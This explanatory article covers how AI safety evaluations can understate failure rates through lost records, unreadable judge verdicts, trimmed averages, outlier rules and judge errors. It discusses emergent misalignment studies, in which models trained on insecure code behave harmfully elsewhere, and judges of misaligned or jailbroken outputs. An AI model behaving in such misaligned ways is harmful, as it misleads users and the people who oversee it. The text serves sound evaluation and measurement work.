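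Inspect can also send refused requests to a different model if the user turns this on. For example, a request that Claude Fable 5 declines can go to Claude Opus 4.8. Later turns may then go straight to the second model, so after one early refusal, most of a long conversation could come from a model that the evaluator didn't mean to test. Inspect logs which model produced each reply and how many replies came from a replacement, but it doesn't log the category of the original refusal when the second model answers.

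### Unreadable verdicts from the judge

The judge can fail even when the system has finished normally. If Inspect can't find a grade in a judge model's reply, it marks the record as unscored and leaves it out of the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four records: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the first two. Its summary shows two scored records and one unscored record but leaves out the scoring error, which Inspect lists elsewhere.

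Several of Inspect's built-in scorers mark an empty answer from the tested system as incorrect and include it in the average as zero, as UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes. If an evaluator adapts such a scorer so that a score of one means harm, an empty answer will count as safe.

The judge may fail most often on the worst records. DataRobot's *safety refusal* describes a test of whether agents decline harmful requests, and notes that a content filter can block the judge on some adversarial prompts. DataRobot marks those records as inconclusive because the agent hasn't failed, but if the evaluator then drops all inconclusive records, the estimate leaves out some of the prompts most likely to cause harm.

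If the judge's provider returns an error, Inspect's retry setting may rerun the tested system as well as the judge. The new answer, which may be harmless, then replaces the one the judge never scored. It is safer to save the original answer and send it to another judge or a person.

### The coherence filter in emergent misalignment research

Some studies remove outputs that are too incoherent to interpret. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026) used such a filter to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

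GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. The researchers excluded answers with a coherence score below 50 and classed the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30. They raised the coherence cutoff to 95 for base models, which have not had the usual training to act as assistants, so the misalignment rates for the two kinds of model are based on differently filtered answers.

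The study's supplementary information doesn't give a reason for the filter. In a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, Ed and Anna report that one of the original study's open models, a version of Qwen-Coder-32B trained on insecure code, was misaligned 6% of the time and incoherent in 33% of all responses. They write that this made the misaligned behaviour hard to isolate and analyse. That is a good reason to exclude incoherent answers from a study of how misalignment arises, but not from an estimate of how often a model produces harmful text.

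How much the filter could matter depends partly on whether the 6% is a share of all answers or only of coherent ones. Ed and Anna count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, and their wording suggests that the 6% is a share of all answers. But when the Nature study tracked misalignment during training, it measured it as a share of coherent answers only. The table covers two cases, one where all the excluded answers are aligned and one where all are misaligned.

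| Meaning of the 6% | Coherent and misaligned, per 100 answers | Overall rate if no excluded answer is misaligned | Overall rate if every excluded answer is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 6 | 6% | 39% |
| Share of coherent answers | 4 | 4% | 37% |

If 6% is the share of all answers, the rate among coherent answers is 9% (6 out of 67). The upper figures are probably much too high, since many incoherent answers may be harmless nonsense. The range also doesn't account for disagreement between judges. Publishing the alignment scores of the excluded answers would narrow the range.

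The filter also affects comparisons between models. Ed and Anna trained new models that were misaligned in up to 40% of answers and coherent in 99%. Incoherent answers could change that 40% by only about one percentage point. The new models would therefore still be more misaligned than the old one in the most extreme case, but the difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 points.

Any answers that the alignment judge marked "CODE" or "REFUSAL" instead of giving a number also need to be counted separately. The supplementary information doesn't explain how these answers affect the rate. This could matter for the Qwen model, which often answered unrelated questions with code.

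### Averages and later corrections

An evaluator may run each input several times and average the scores. By default, Inspect leaves unscored runs out of the average. If an input is run twice, and one run is scored safe while the other has an unreadable verdict, the input counts as completely safe. The summary then shows no unscored records, because Inspect counts them after averaging. The missing verdict is visible only in the scores of the individual runs.

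People can also change scores after the evaluation, for example to correct a judge's mistake. Inspect keeps the original score and every later edit, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains. The evaluator can use this history to check whether reviewers corrected apparent failures more often than apparent passes. If reviewers looked for mistakes only among the failures, they would lower the measured failure rate even if the judge had wrongly passed as many responses as it had wrongly failed.

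### Accounting for every record

An evaluator can put these losses in one table, with a column for each length band and a row for each reason. Every record, lost or counted, goes in exactly one row. The table below covers the invented evaluation, with a 40-turn limit and made-up losses.

| What happened | Short | Long | All | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | Original list of inputs |
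| Removed as a duplicate | 200 | 0 | 200 | Saved count of copies |
| Error, so no score | 20 | 12 | 32 | Error field of each record |
| No readable verdict | 10 | 8 | 18 | Scores of individual runs |
| Below the quality cutoff | 40 | 10 | 50 | Saved output of the filter |
| Counted | 9,630 | 70 | 9,700 | Number of scored records |
| Counted, but partly answered by another model | 30 | 10 | 40 | Fallback count |
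| Counted, but stopped at the limit | 0 | 60 | 60 | Turn count |
| Counted and complete | 9,600 | 0 | 9,600 | Remaining records |

The ten long conversations that switched models also hit the limit, but they appear only in the row for the switch.

The evaluator counted 97% of the records, but 30% of the long conversations are missing, compared with 2.7% of the short ones. None of the long conversations ran to the end.

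Suppose the losses within each band are unrelated to failure, the risk per turn is constant within each band, and the replacement model is as risky as the tested one. Losing 30 long conversations would lower the expected failure rate from 6.0 to 4.6 per 10,000. Stopping the other 70 at turn 40 would lower it further, to 2.4. The shortened conversations, which the evaluator still counted, would therefore cause more of the error than the missing ones.

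## What outlier rules and trimmed averages do to a failure rate

Even if every record is present, an evaluator can lose the failures when summarising the scores, either by deleting the records that an outlier rule flags or by reporting a median or trimmed mean instead of an ordinary average. These methods come from robust statistics, which studies how much a result changes when some of the data don't fit the analyst's assumptions. They are good at estimating a typical value from flawed measurements, but when failures are rare, they can give a failure rate of exactly zero.

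### What robust methods protect against

Suppose most measurements of a distance follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but a few come from a faulty instrument or a typing mistake. Statisticians describe this with a contamination model:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εG

Here F is the distribution of the data as collected, F₀ is the distribution the analyst wants to learn about, G is the distribution of the bad measurements, and ε is their share of the data.

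The statistician John Tukey used such a model in 1960 to show that contamination too slight to notice could seriously harm standard methods (Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*). For example, in perfectly normal data, the average distance from the mean is a 12% less efficient measure of spread than the standard deviation, but tiny departures from normality are enough to make it the better one (Hampel, 2001, *Robust statistics*). In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, Huber (1992) found that the estimates of the centre that hold up best under contamination lie between the mean and the median.

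Real data often need this protection. According to Hampel, gross errors usually make up 1% to 10% of routine scientific data and can exceed 20% in fields such as medicine.

For a small example, take seven outputs with severity scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 90, where higher is worse.

| Summary | How to calculate it | Result | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Divide the total by seven | 15 | 0% |
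| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest scores, then average | 2.8 | 14% |
| Winsorized mean | Replace the lowest and highest scores with their neighbours, then average | 2.9 | 14% |
| Median | Take the middle score | 3 | 50% |
| Standard deviation | Take the usual measure of spread | 33 | 0% |
| Interquartile range | Subtract the first quartile from the third | 2 | 25% |
| Median absolute deviation | Take the median distance from the median | 1 | 50% |

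The breakdown point of a summary is the largest share of records that can be arbitrarily bad without making the summary useless. The table gives breakdown points for large samples. For a trimmed mean, the breakdown point equals the share trimmed from each end, which is one in seven here.

The influence function measures the effect of a much smaller change. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimate. If T is the summary and δₓ stands for records that all have the value x, then

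IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε as ε approaches 0

Tukey's version for actual data, the sensitivity curve, adds one record with the value x and multiplies the change in the summary by the new number of records. Without the 90, the example's mean and median are both 2.5. Adding the 90 gives a sensitivity of 87.5 for the mean and 3.5 for the median. If someone had typed 9,000 instead, the mean's sensitivity would be 8,997.5 and the median's would still be 3.5.

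Tukey expected winsorizing to be gentler than trimming, because it still counts each extreme record instead of dropping it. According to Huber, trimming turned out to do what winsorizing was meant to do. A very high score still affects a trimmed mean by taking up one of the places trimmed from the top, but how high it is makes no difference.

Robust measures of spread also help find odd records. Tukey's rule flags anything more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third. In the example these limits, called fences, are −1 and 7, so the rule flags the 90. A rule based on the standard deviation can miss it, because the 90 inflates the standard deviation and so is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. In a set of ten or fewer records, no score can be three standard deviations from the mean.

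The median and the trimmed mean describe the outputs far better than the mean does if the 90 is a typing error, but they hide the most important result if it is a real and very harmful output. Hampel warns that some outliers are genuine and may matter more than anything else in the sample. When a surveying point seems to have moved, the cause may be a mistake or a real shift in the ground. He advises setting outliers aside for separate treatment.

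The contamination model assumes the analyst wants to know about F₀ and not G. The invented evaluation has the same form, with short conversations as F₀, long ones as G and ε = 0.01, but the evaluator wants the failure rate for the whole mixture F, and most of the failures come from G.

### Trimmed averages of yes/no outcomes

If we score each failure as 1 and every other record as 0, the ordinary mean is the failure rate p. A trimmed mean sorts the records from lowest to highest, drops a share a from each end, and averages the rest. The failures are all at the top, so if p is at most a, trimming removes every one of them and the trimmed mean is 0.

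If p is larger than a, then (p − a)n failures remain among (1 − 2a)n records, so the trimmed mean is

(p − a) / (1 − 2a)

This holds up to p = 1 − a. Beyond that point, trimming has removed all the zeros and the result is 1.

| True failure rate | 5% trimmed from each end | 10% trimmed from each end | Interquartile mean (25%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
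| 20% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 70% | 100% |

An interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the records, therefore shows no failures until the true rate passes 25%, and a median shows none until it passes 50%. Even light trimming can remove most or all of the failures when they are rare. If the invented evaluation finds six failures in 10,000 conversations, removing five records from each end leaves one failure in 9,990, and removing six from each end leaves none.

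Winsorizing fails more abruptly than trimming. Suppose an evaluator scores each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, then replaces the top and bottom 10% of scores with the nearest remaining score. If the true failure rate is 12%, the highest remaining score is 1, so the winsorized mean is still correct. If the true rate is 9%, the highest remaining score is 0, so every failure becomes a pass. An evaluator who tested the method only on a system that fails often would miss this problem. Clipping large sampling weights, a related step, can also lower an estimated failure rate.

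The usual error bar doesn't reveal the problem either. Huber notes that the winsorized data give the correct standard error for a trimmed mean in large samples. When p is below a, those data are all zeros, so the evaluator would report a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero.

Yes/no scores also don't need the protection of trimming. One mistyped severity can move an average by any amount, but one wrong yes/no score among 10,000 records moves the failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points. If a share ε of the scores is wrong, the error in the rate is at most ε. Even a small error can be large compared with a rare failure rate, though. In the invented evaluation, ten false alarms would outnumber the six real failures. Trimming would remove the false alarms and the real failures together, so someone has to check the flagged records instead.

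### What outlier rules flag

Outlier rules can also single out the failures. If fewer than 25% of yes/no scores are failures, the first and third quartiles are both 0. The interquartile range is then 0, so both fences are at 0, and Tukey's rule flags every failure and nothing else. A rule based on the median absolute deviation does the same whenever fewer than half the records are failures.

For a rule that flags records more than c standard deviations from the mean, a failure lies outside the limit when

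1 − p > c√(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to p < 1 / (1 + c²)

With the common cutoff of three standard deviations, the rule flags every failure if the failure rate is below 10%. *When Tukey meets Chauvenet* (Lin, Zhang and Tong, 2025) describes an older rule, Chauvenet's criterion, that becomes more lenient as the sample grows. It flags a record if the probability of a value at least that extreme under a normal distribution is below 0.5/n, where n is the number of records. For 10,000 records, the cutoff is about 4.06 standard deviations, so the criterion still flags every failure if the failure rate is below about 5.7%.

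Few people would knowingly apply such a rule to a column of zeros and ones, though a script that cleans every numeric column would do it automatically. People would more naturally apply one to length or severity. Suppose the middle half of the conversations in the invented evaluation have between 2 and 6 turns. The interquartile range is then 4, so the upper fence is 12 turns, and all 100 long conversations are above it. Deleting every conversation above the fence would therefore remove at least as many failures as dropping the longest 1%.

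The 1.5 multiplier is still the usual choice, according to *ggskewboxplots* (2025), which describes software for drawing boxplots of skewed data. It works reasonably well for data that are roughly normal. In skewed data it flags many correct records:

| Distribution with no errors in it | Share of records flagged | Share of the total held by those records |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7% | Depends on the mean |
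| Exponential | 4.8% | 19% |
| Standard lognormal | 7.8% | 34% |
| Pareto with index 2 | 9.4% | 31% |

The last three distributions have long right tails, and the Pareto's is the heaviest. With index 2, doubling a high threshold cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter.

If the smallest possible value in the Pareto distribution is 1, the share of records above x is 1/x². The quartiles are 1.155 and 2, so the upper fence is 2 + 1.5 × 0.845, or 3.27. The share of records above the fence is 1/3.27², or 9.4%. Records above x contribute 1/x of the total, so those above the fence contribute 1/3.27, or 31%. Deleting them would lower the average by 23%, although none of them is an error.

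Jordanova and Petkova (2017), in *Measuring heavy-tailedness of distributions*, give the same shares of flagged records for the normal and the Pareto. Their table implies 4.3% for the exponential, apparently because of a misprint, since the entry for the exponential's mirror image adds up to 4.8%.

Making the rule stricter only partly helps. Tukey also defined outer fences at three interquartile ranges. Jordanova and Petkova calculate that only about two in a million normal records lie beyond them, but 4.9% of records from the Pareto do. Chauvenet's criterion adjusts for sample size but has the same problem. On average, it flags about half a record in 10,000 normal records and about 64 in 10,000 exponential records.

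Jordanova and Petkova advise against excluding outliers, because they contain information about the distribution. They use the share of flagged records to judge what kind of tail the data have. If a fence flags 9% of the severity scores, an evaluator could take that as a sign of a heavy tail, but it would be poor evidence that 9% of the scores are wrong.

### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

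Trimming is respected in AI research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean, a trimmed average, for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. Researchers often tested these algorithms on dozens of Atari games but trained them only three to ten times per game, because training was expensive.

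An ordinary mean over such results can depend on a few games. In one comparison, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which pulled up their overall means. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The median also varies a lot between sets of runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers would need about 50 to 100 runs per game to get a reliable median on a benchmark of 26 games. The interquartile mean gave much narrower error bars from the same number of runs.

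The method is still in use. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports its results this way, explaining that the interquartile mean reduces the effect of outliers and loses less statistical power than the median.

This makes sense for asking which algorithm usually learns better, but it can hide failures if an evaluator uses it to summarise safety results. Suppose a system never fails in 18 of 20 categories of request and fails 30% of the time in the other two. The mean failure rate over categories is 3%. The interquartile mean drops the five highest and five lowest categories, including both categories with failures, and gives 0%.

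Alongside the interquartile mean, Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting the optimality gap and plotting the survival function, which is the share of runs above every possible score. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, with no credit for exceeding it. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the target is 1, the optimality gap equals the failure rate. On the Atari games, some algorithms ranked differently by optimality gap than by interquartile mean. Newer algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level.

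### Summaries that keep the tail

For yes/no outcomes, the untrimmed failure rate already counts every failure. When the judge gives severity scores, the evaluator can also summarize the worst ones.

A high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, shows where the worst 1% of records begin but not how bad they are. Expected shortfall is the average severity within the worst stated share of records. If Q(t) is the t quantile of severity, the expected shortfall for the worst share s is

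ES(s) = (1/s) × the integral of Q(t) from t = 1 − s to t = 1

To estimate the conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called tail value at risk (TVaR), for the worst 1% of 10,000 records, the evaluator averages the 100 highest scores.

The choice of summary statistic can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose every output of system A has a severity of 2, while 99% of system B's outputs have a severity of 1 and the other 1% have a severity of 101.

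| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 2 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 2 | 1 |
| 99.5th percentile | 2 | 101 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 2 | 21 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 2 | 101 |

The median, the trimmed mean and the 99th percentile all make B look safer. The 99th percentile misses B's severe outputs because they begin just above it. Any quantile can miss outputs in the tail beyond it, whereas expected shortfall averages over that whole tail.

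With yes/no scores, expected shortfall is the failure rate among the worst share s of records. It equals p/s when the overall failure rate p is at most s, and 1 otherwise. At the invented evaluation's rate of 6 per 10,000, it is 6% for the worst 1% of records. This is the overall failure rate multiplied by 100, so it adds no information.

Another option is to run each input k times and keep the worst result. Each extra run is another chance to fail, like each extra reply in a long conversation. The two systems described earlier both fail 6 times in 10,000, the first always on the same inputs and the second at random on any input. If we keep the worst of ten runs, the first still fails on 6 inputs per 10,000, but the second fails on about 60.

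The worst of k runs is a realistic measure if users can retry a request k times. It doesn't estimate the failure rate for a single use, and results with different values of k aren't comparable.

### Do tail-aware rankings differ in practice?

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compared tail-aware rankings with the commonly used mean win rate, which ranks models by how often they beat the others. The study tested 12 models on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic quality measures into one score per output.

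Their tail-aware ranking uses second-order stochastic dominance. One model dominates another if its worst 1% of outputs are, on average, at least as good as the other's worst 1%, and the same holds for every other percentage up to 100%. Real models rarely meet this condition exactly, so the researchers ranked them by how far each comparison was from meeting it.

Flan-T5 ranked 6th by mean win rate but last of 12 in the tail-aware ranking. The win rate doesn't measure the size of losses, and a model can win many comparisons narrowly while losing the rest badly.

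Much of this fall came from taking account of the size of wins and losses rather than from the extra weight on bad outputs. Flan-T5 came 11th even under first-order dominance, which compares the models at every quantile without extra weight on the worst ones. When the researchers ranked the models on each measure separately and then combined the rankings, it came 5th by win rate, 8th by first-order dominance and 12th by second-order dominance.

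The study is good evidence against ranking models by win rate alone, but weaker evidence about ordinary averages, because its baseline was the win rate. The instruction test also measured quality, not safety. Nitsure and colleagues did test five models for toxic text, but they didn't report a win-rate ranking for that test, and their first-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rarer, can distinguish models that have nearly the same mean and expected shortfall. Zhou gave four open-weight models 30,000 prompts each, scored their replies for toxicity, and found no reliable evidence that tail shape can do this. This is a reason to start with expected shortfall before estimating tail shape, but Zhou didn't test whether expected shortfall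 adds any information beyond the mean.

In a pilot for the same study, Zhou ran one model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 prompts without noise and with three levels of random noise added to its input. Without noise, the mean toxicity was 0.00271 and the expected shortfall, the average within the worst 10% of replies, was 0.0206. Those replies accounted for about 76% of the total measured toxicity (0.1 × 0.0206 / 0.00271). The mean and the expected shortfall ranked the four noise levels in the same order. This may be because an ordinary mean already depends largely on the tail when most of the total is there.

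Trimming 10% from each end would have discarded that 76%. The trimmed mean without noise could be at most 0.0008, less than a third of the ordinary mean.

Keeping the tail also keeps any errors in it. Suppose someone enters 9,999 as a placeholder for one missing severity score among system A's 10,000 records. A's expected shortfall for the worst 1% rises from 2 to 102, which makes A look slightly worse than B, while its trimmed mean stays at 2. Huber reports that Tukey thought it proper to use classical and robust methods side by side and to think hard when they differ enough to matter. Here the expected shortfall and the trimmed mean differ because of one bad record in system A and 100 real outputs in system B, and the only way to tell these cases apart is to check the records.

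## Deciding whether an odd record is an error or a real failure

Some odd records are errors, and an evaluator who leaves them all uncorrected will also get the wrong failure rate. These errors matter most when failures are rare. For example, an answer key may contain a wrong answer, a tool may break during a run, or a judge may mistake a safe reply for a harmful one.

Suppose the judge in the invented evaluation wrongly flags 0.1% of safe conversations and misses 10% of failures.

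| | Conversations | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6 | 5.4 |
| Safe | 9,994 | 10.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 15.4 |

The judge reports about 15 failures per 10,000 when the true number is 6, and only about 35% of its flags are real.

Many judges are less accurate than this. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a judge model with people on 320 outputs. The judge flagged 85.1% of the misaligned outputs and 1.1% of the others. About 15% of the outputs were misaligned, so 93% of the judge's flags were correct. With the same error rates, it would flag about 115 of the invented conversations, and only about five of those would be failures.

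Some judges flag safe replies far more often than they miss unsafe ones. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested agents with a memory of earlier tasks, a judge flagged 287 replies as unsafe. A human annotator disagreed with 112 of those flags and found only two unsafe replies that the judge had missed. *SARSteer* (2025) found 43 false alarms and three misses in 500 replies. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested something safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified labels to test judges on attempts to break models' safeguards, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

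### Correcting the rate for judge errors

If the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, a formula can correct the rate. Let p be the true failure rate, a the share of safe records that the judge flags (its false-positive rate), and m the share of failures that it misses. The flagged rate q is then

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting a from both sides gives q − a = p(1 − a − m), so

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − m)

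This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. In the invented evaluation, the estimate is (0.00154 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001 − 0.1), which is the correct rate of 6 per 10,000.

The result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The table keeps the flagged rate at 15.4 per 10,000 and the miss rate at 10%.

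| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1 |
| 0.05% | 11.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 0.15% | 0.4 |
| 0.2% | −5.1 |

The miss rate matters much less. Assuming 20% instead of 10% would only raise the corrected rate from 6.0 to 6.8.

To estimate the false-positive rate, the evaluator needs records that people have confirmed are safe. With 1,000 such records, the judge will wrongly flag one on average. But it has a 37% chance of flagging none, which would make the corrected rate 17 per 10,000, and a 26% chance of flagging two or more, which would make it negative.

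*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals by repeating the correction 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates. This shows the uncertainty without reducing it. With 1,000 checked records, the corrected rate would typically be off by about 12 per 10,000, compared with about 10 for the uncorrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology that also found the correction can increase the average squared error.

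Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, 1 − a − m, known as Youden's J. When J is small, the corrected rate is unstable because its variance grows in proportion to 1/J². But a high J does not make the correction reliable when failures are rare. In the invented evaluation, J is 0.899, close to its maximum of 1, and the correction is still unreliable because false alarms outnumber real failures.

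Another method, PPI++, performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the failure rate in a set of human-labelled records and adjusts that rate using the judge's scores. It won't help much here either, because a random set of 1,000 labelled conversations has a 55% chance of containing no failures.

Correcting one system's results with a judge's error rates on another system can also go wrong. Fiedler had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

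In a safety test, this could penalise a system that explains its refusals, since explanations caused the false alarms in *SARSteer*. Suppose a second system also fails 6 times in 10,000, but the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of its safe conversations, compared with 0.1% for the first system. Correcting the second system's results with the judge's error rates for the first would give an estimate of about 17 failures per 10,000.

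It would take about 120,000 checked safe records to reduce the uncertainty caused by the false-positive rate to 1 per 10,000. Having people read the 15 flagged conversations is much easier.

### How review has changed reported results

Judge models can disagree greatly about the same outputs. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* compared three judges on the same 400 answers from a model that showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice. All three used the same cutoffs for alignment and coherence. GPT-4o classed 9.85% of answers as misaligned (39 of the 396 in its count), GPT-OSS 5.75%, and Llama-3.1-8B 0.50%.

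The post's author then read 100 of the answers, choosing many on which the judges disagreed or a score was close to a cutoff. GPT-4o's flags were mostly right by the author's stricter standard, but it missed some misaligned answers, and the other two judges flagged fewer answers. Even the highest of the three rates could therefore be too low. But only one person labelled the answers, and the sample contains too many hard cases to estimate a rate for all 400.

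Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to make such measurements less dependent on one judge. They wrote separate scoring instructions for eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, and used two judges from different model families. They also tested 15 combinations of cutoffs to see whether the ranking of models changed. They left verdicts that were too unclear to read out of the main analysis and reported them separately.

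Domingues and colleagues also measured whether training had made the models less capable, because they didn't want to count incompetence as misalignment. As with incoherent answers, a failure rate should include harm whether it comes from incompetence or misalignment.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks, many of which researchers considered solved. People often blamed the models' remaining errors on bad questions. The team gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys, deleted questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

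| Benchmark | Average errors per model before | After | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school maths) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Bad questions caused most of the errors on SVAMP but few on Winograd, so it would have been wrong to blame them for all the remaining errors. Removing the false errors also made real ones easier to find. For example, the researchers noticed that some models named the first event when asked which of two happened second. When the researchers wrote more questions of this type, three models available in January 2025 each got over 85% wrong.

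Deleting ambiguous questions made sense for Vendrow and colleagues because they wanted to know whether models reliably answer clear ones. A safety evaluator who wants to know how often a model fails in real use should keep ambiguous requests, because users will send them.

Coding benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of those faults made models look better than they were: in 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too weak and could pass an incomplete solution.

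### Why reviewers should also read unflagged records

Reviewing only the flagged records can lower the failure rate but never raise it, because reviewers can't find the failures that the judge missed.

Some of the benchmark audits had a similar limitation. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified because one of its models didn't consistently solve them. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed bad questions on which every model agreed with the answer key. If the key was wrong, the models got credit for a wrong answer.

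In the invented evaluation, the judge misses 10% of failures, so reviewers who checked the 15 flagged conversations without error would confirm about 5.4 of the 6 real failures. If the judge missed 60% instead, they would confirm only about 2.4, and they couldn't tell from the flagged conversations that it had missed the rest.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* describes a second audit in which an independent rater read 80 outputs that a judge had scored, including some near the cutoff. The rater confirmed all 14 failures the judge had flagged and found 20 it had missed. If the rater had read only the flagged outputs, the judge would have appeared to make no mistakes. The judge missed 59% of the failures in this sample, but its usual miss rate is probably lower because the sample included borderline cases.

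To estimate how many failures the judge missed, reviewers can read a random sample of the unflagged records. If there are U unflagged records and the reviewers find k failures in a sample of n, then

estimated failures = confirmed flags + U × k/n

Suppose they read 500 of the 9,985 unflagged conversations and find one failure. They would then estimate that they had missed about 20 failures, which would raise the estimated total from about 5 to about 25.

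If the judge misses only 10% of failures, we would expect fewer than one among all the unflagged conversations, so the sample will probably contain none. But finding none in 500 is also consistent with up to about 60 missed failures, because the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. A random sample of this size is therefore too small to show that a judge is good enough to measure a rate of 6 per 10,000, though it can reveal a very bad judge.

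Reviewers can find more failures for the same effort by reading the riskiest records. In the invented evaluation, they could read all 100 long conversations and the 11 or so short ones that the judge flagged. Those conversations would contain about 5.9 of the 6 expected failures, including any that the judge had missed in the long ones. The reviewers should still read a random sample of the other short conversations, in case the judge misses more failures there than expected.

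Reviewers who know that the judge has flagged a record may be more likely to see a failure in it. Mixing flagged and unflagged records and hiding the judge's verdicts reduces this risk. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before using the automated analysis. However, they reviewed only tasks that an automated filter had already flagged.

Reviewers also need to check the label they compare the judge against. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to get models to repeat a false claim, and labelled each answer by whether it repeated the claim. People then reviewed 25 cases where the judge had flagged an answer labelled as not repeating it. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, in two the original label was wrong, and one was unclear, so none was clearly a false alarm.

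### How NASA handled its ozone readings

A trusted source of measurements can be wrong too, as NASA found when its satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) retells a popular story about the discovery. NASA's software supposedly used robust statistics that suppressed unusually low ozone readings, and the agency missed the hole until other scientists published their findings and it rechecked its own data.

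Pukelsheim asked NASA about this and published the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of its ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, and never simply threw them away. It used that threshold because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

In mid-1984, the team processed the readings from October 1983 and saw a sudden increase in these flags. It compared the flagged readings with data from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. The station's data were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

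Bhartia and McPeters (2018) add in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the team noticed the low values within hours. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British Antarctic Survey published the paper that made the ozone hole widely known.

The popular story is partly right, because the software did reject many of the Antarctic readings at first. It calculated ozone from standard profiles with totals between 200 and 650 units, and it flagged anything far outside that range. Counting the flags showed the team where to look, and because the team still had the data, it could recover the low values by extending the profiles.

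NASA's limit of 180 units was based on past measurements, so it flagged a real change as a possible error. An outlier rule based on earlier AI systems could also flag a new kind of failure as a possible error. An evaluator who keeps and counts the flagged records can still discover the failure.

### When to exclude a record

The evaluator should exclude a record only if there is a documented fault in how it was made and the tested system didn't cause that fault. A surprising value is a reason to check the record, but not to delete it.

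| What the reviewer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The log attached a reply to the wrong conversation | Restore the right reply, or exclude the record |
| A tool failed for reasons unrelated to the agent | Rerun the task, and keep the original log |
| The agent crashed the run by deleting a file | Keep the record, and score what the agent did |
| The judge flagged a safe reply | Correct the score, and keep the record |
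| The user's request was confusing | Keep the record |
| The conversation had 300 turns | Keep the record |

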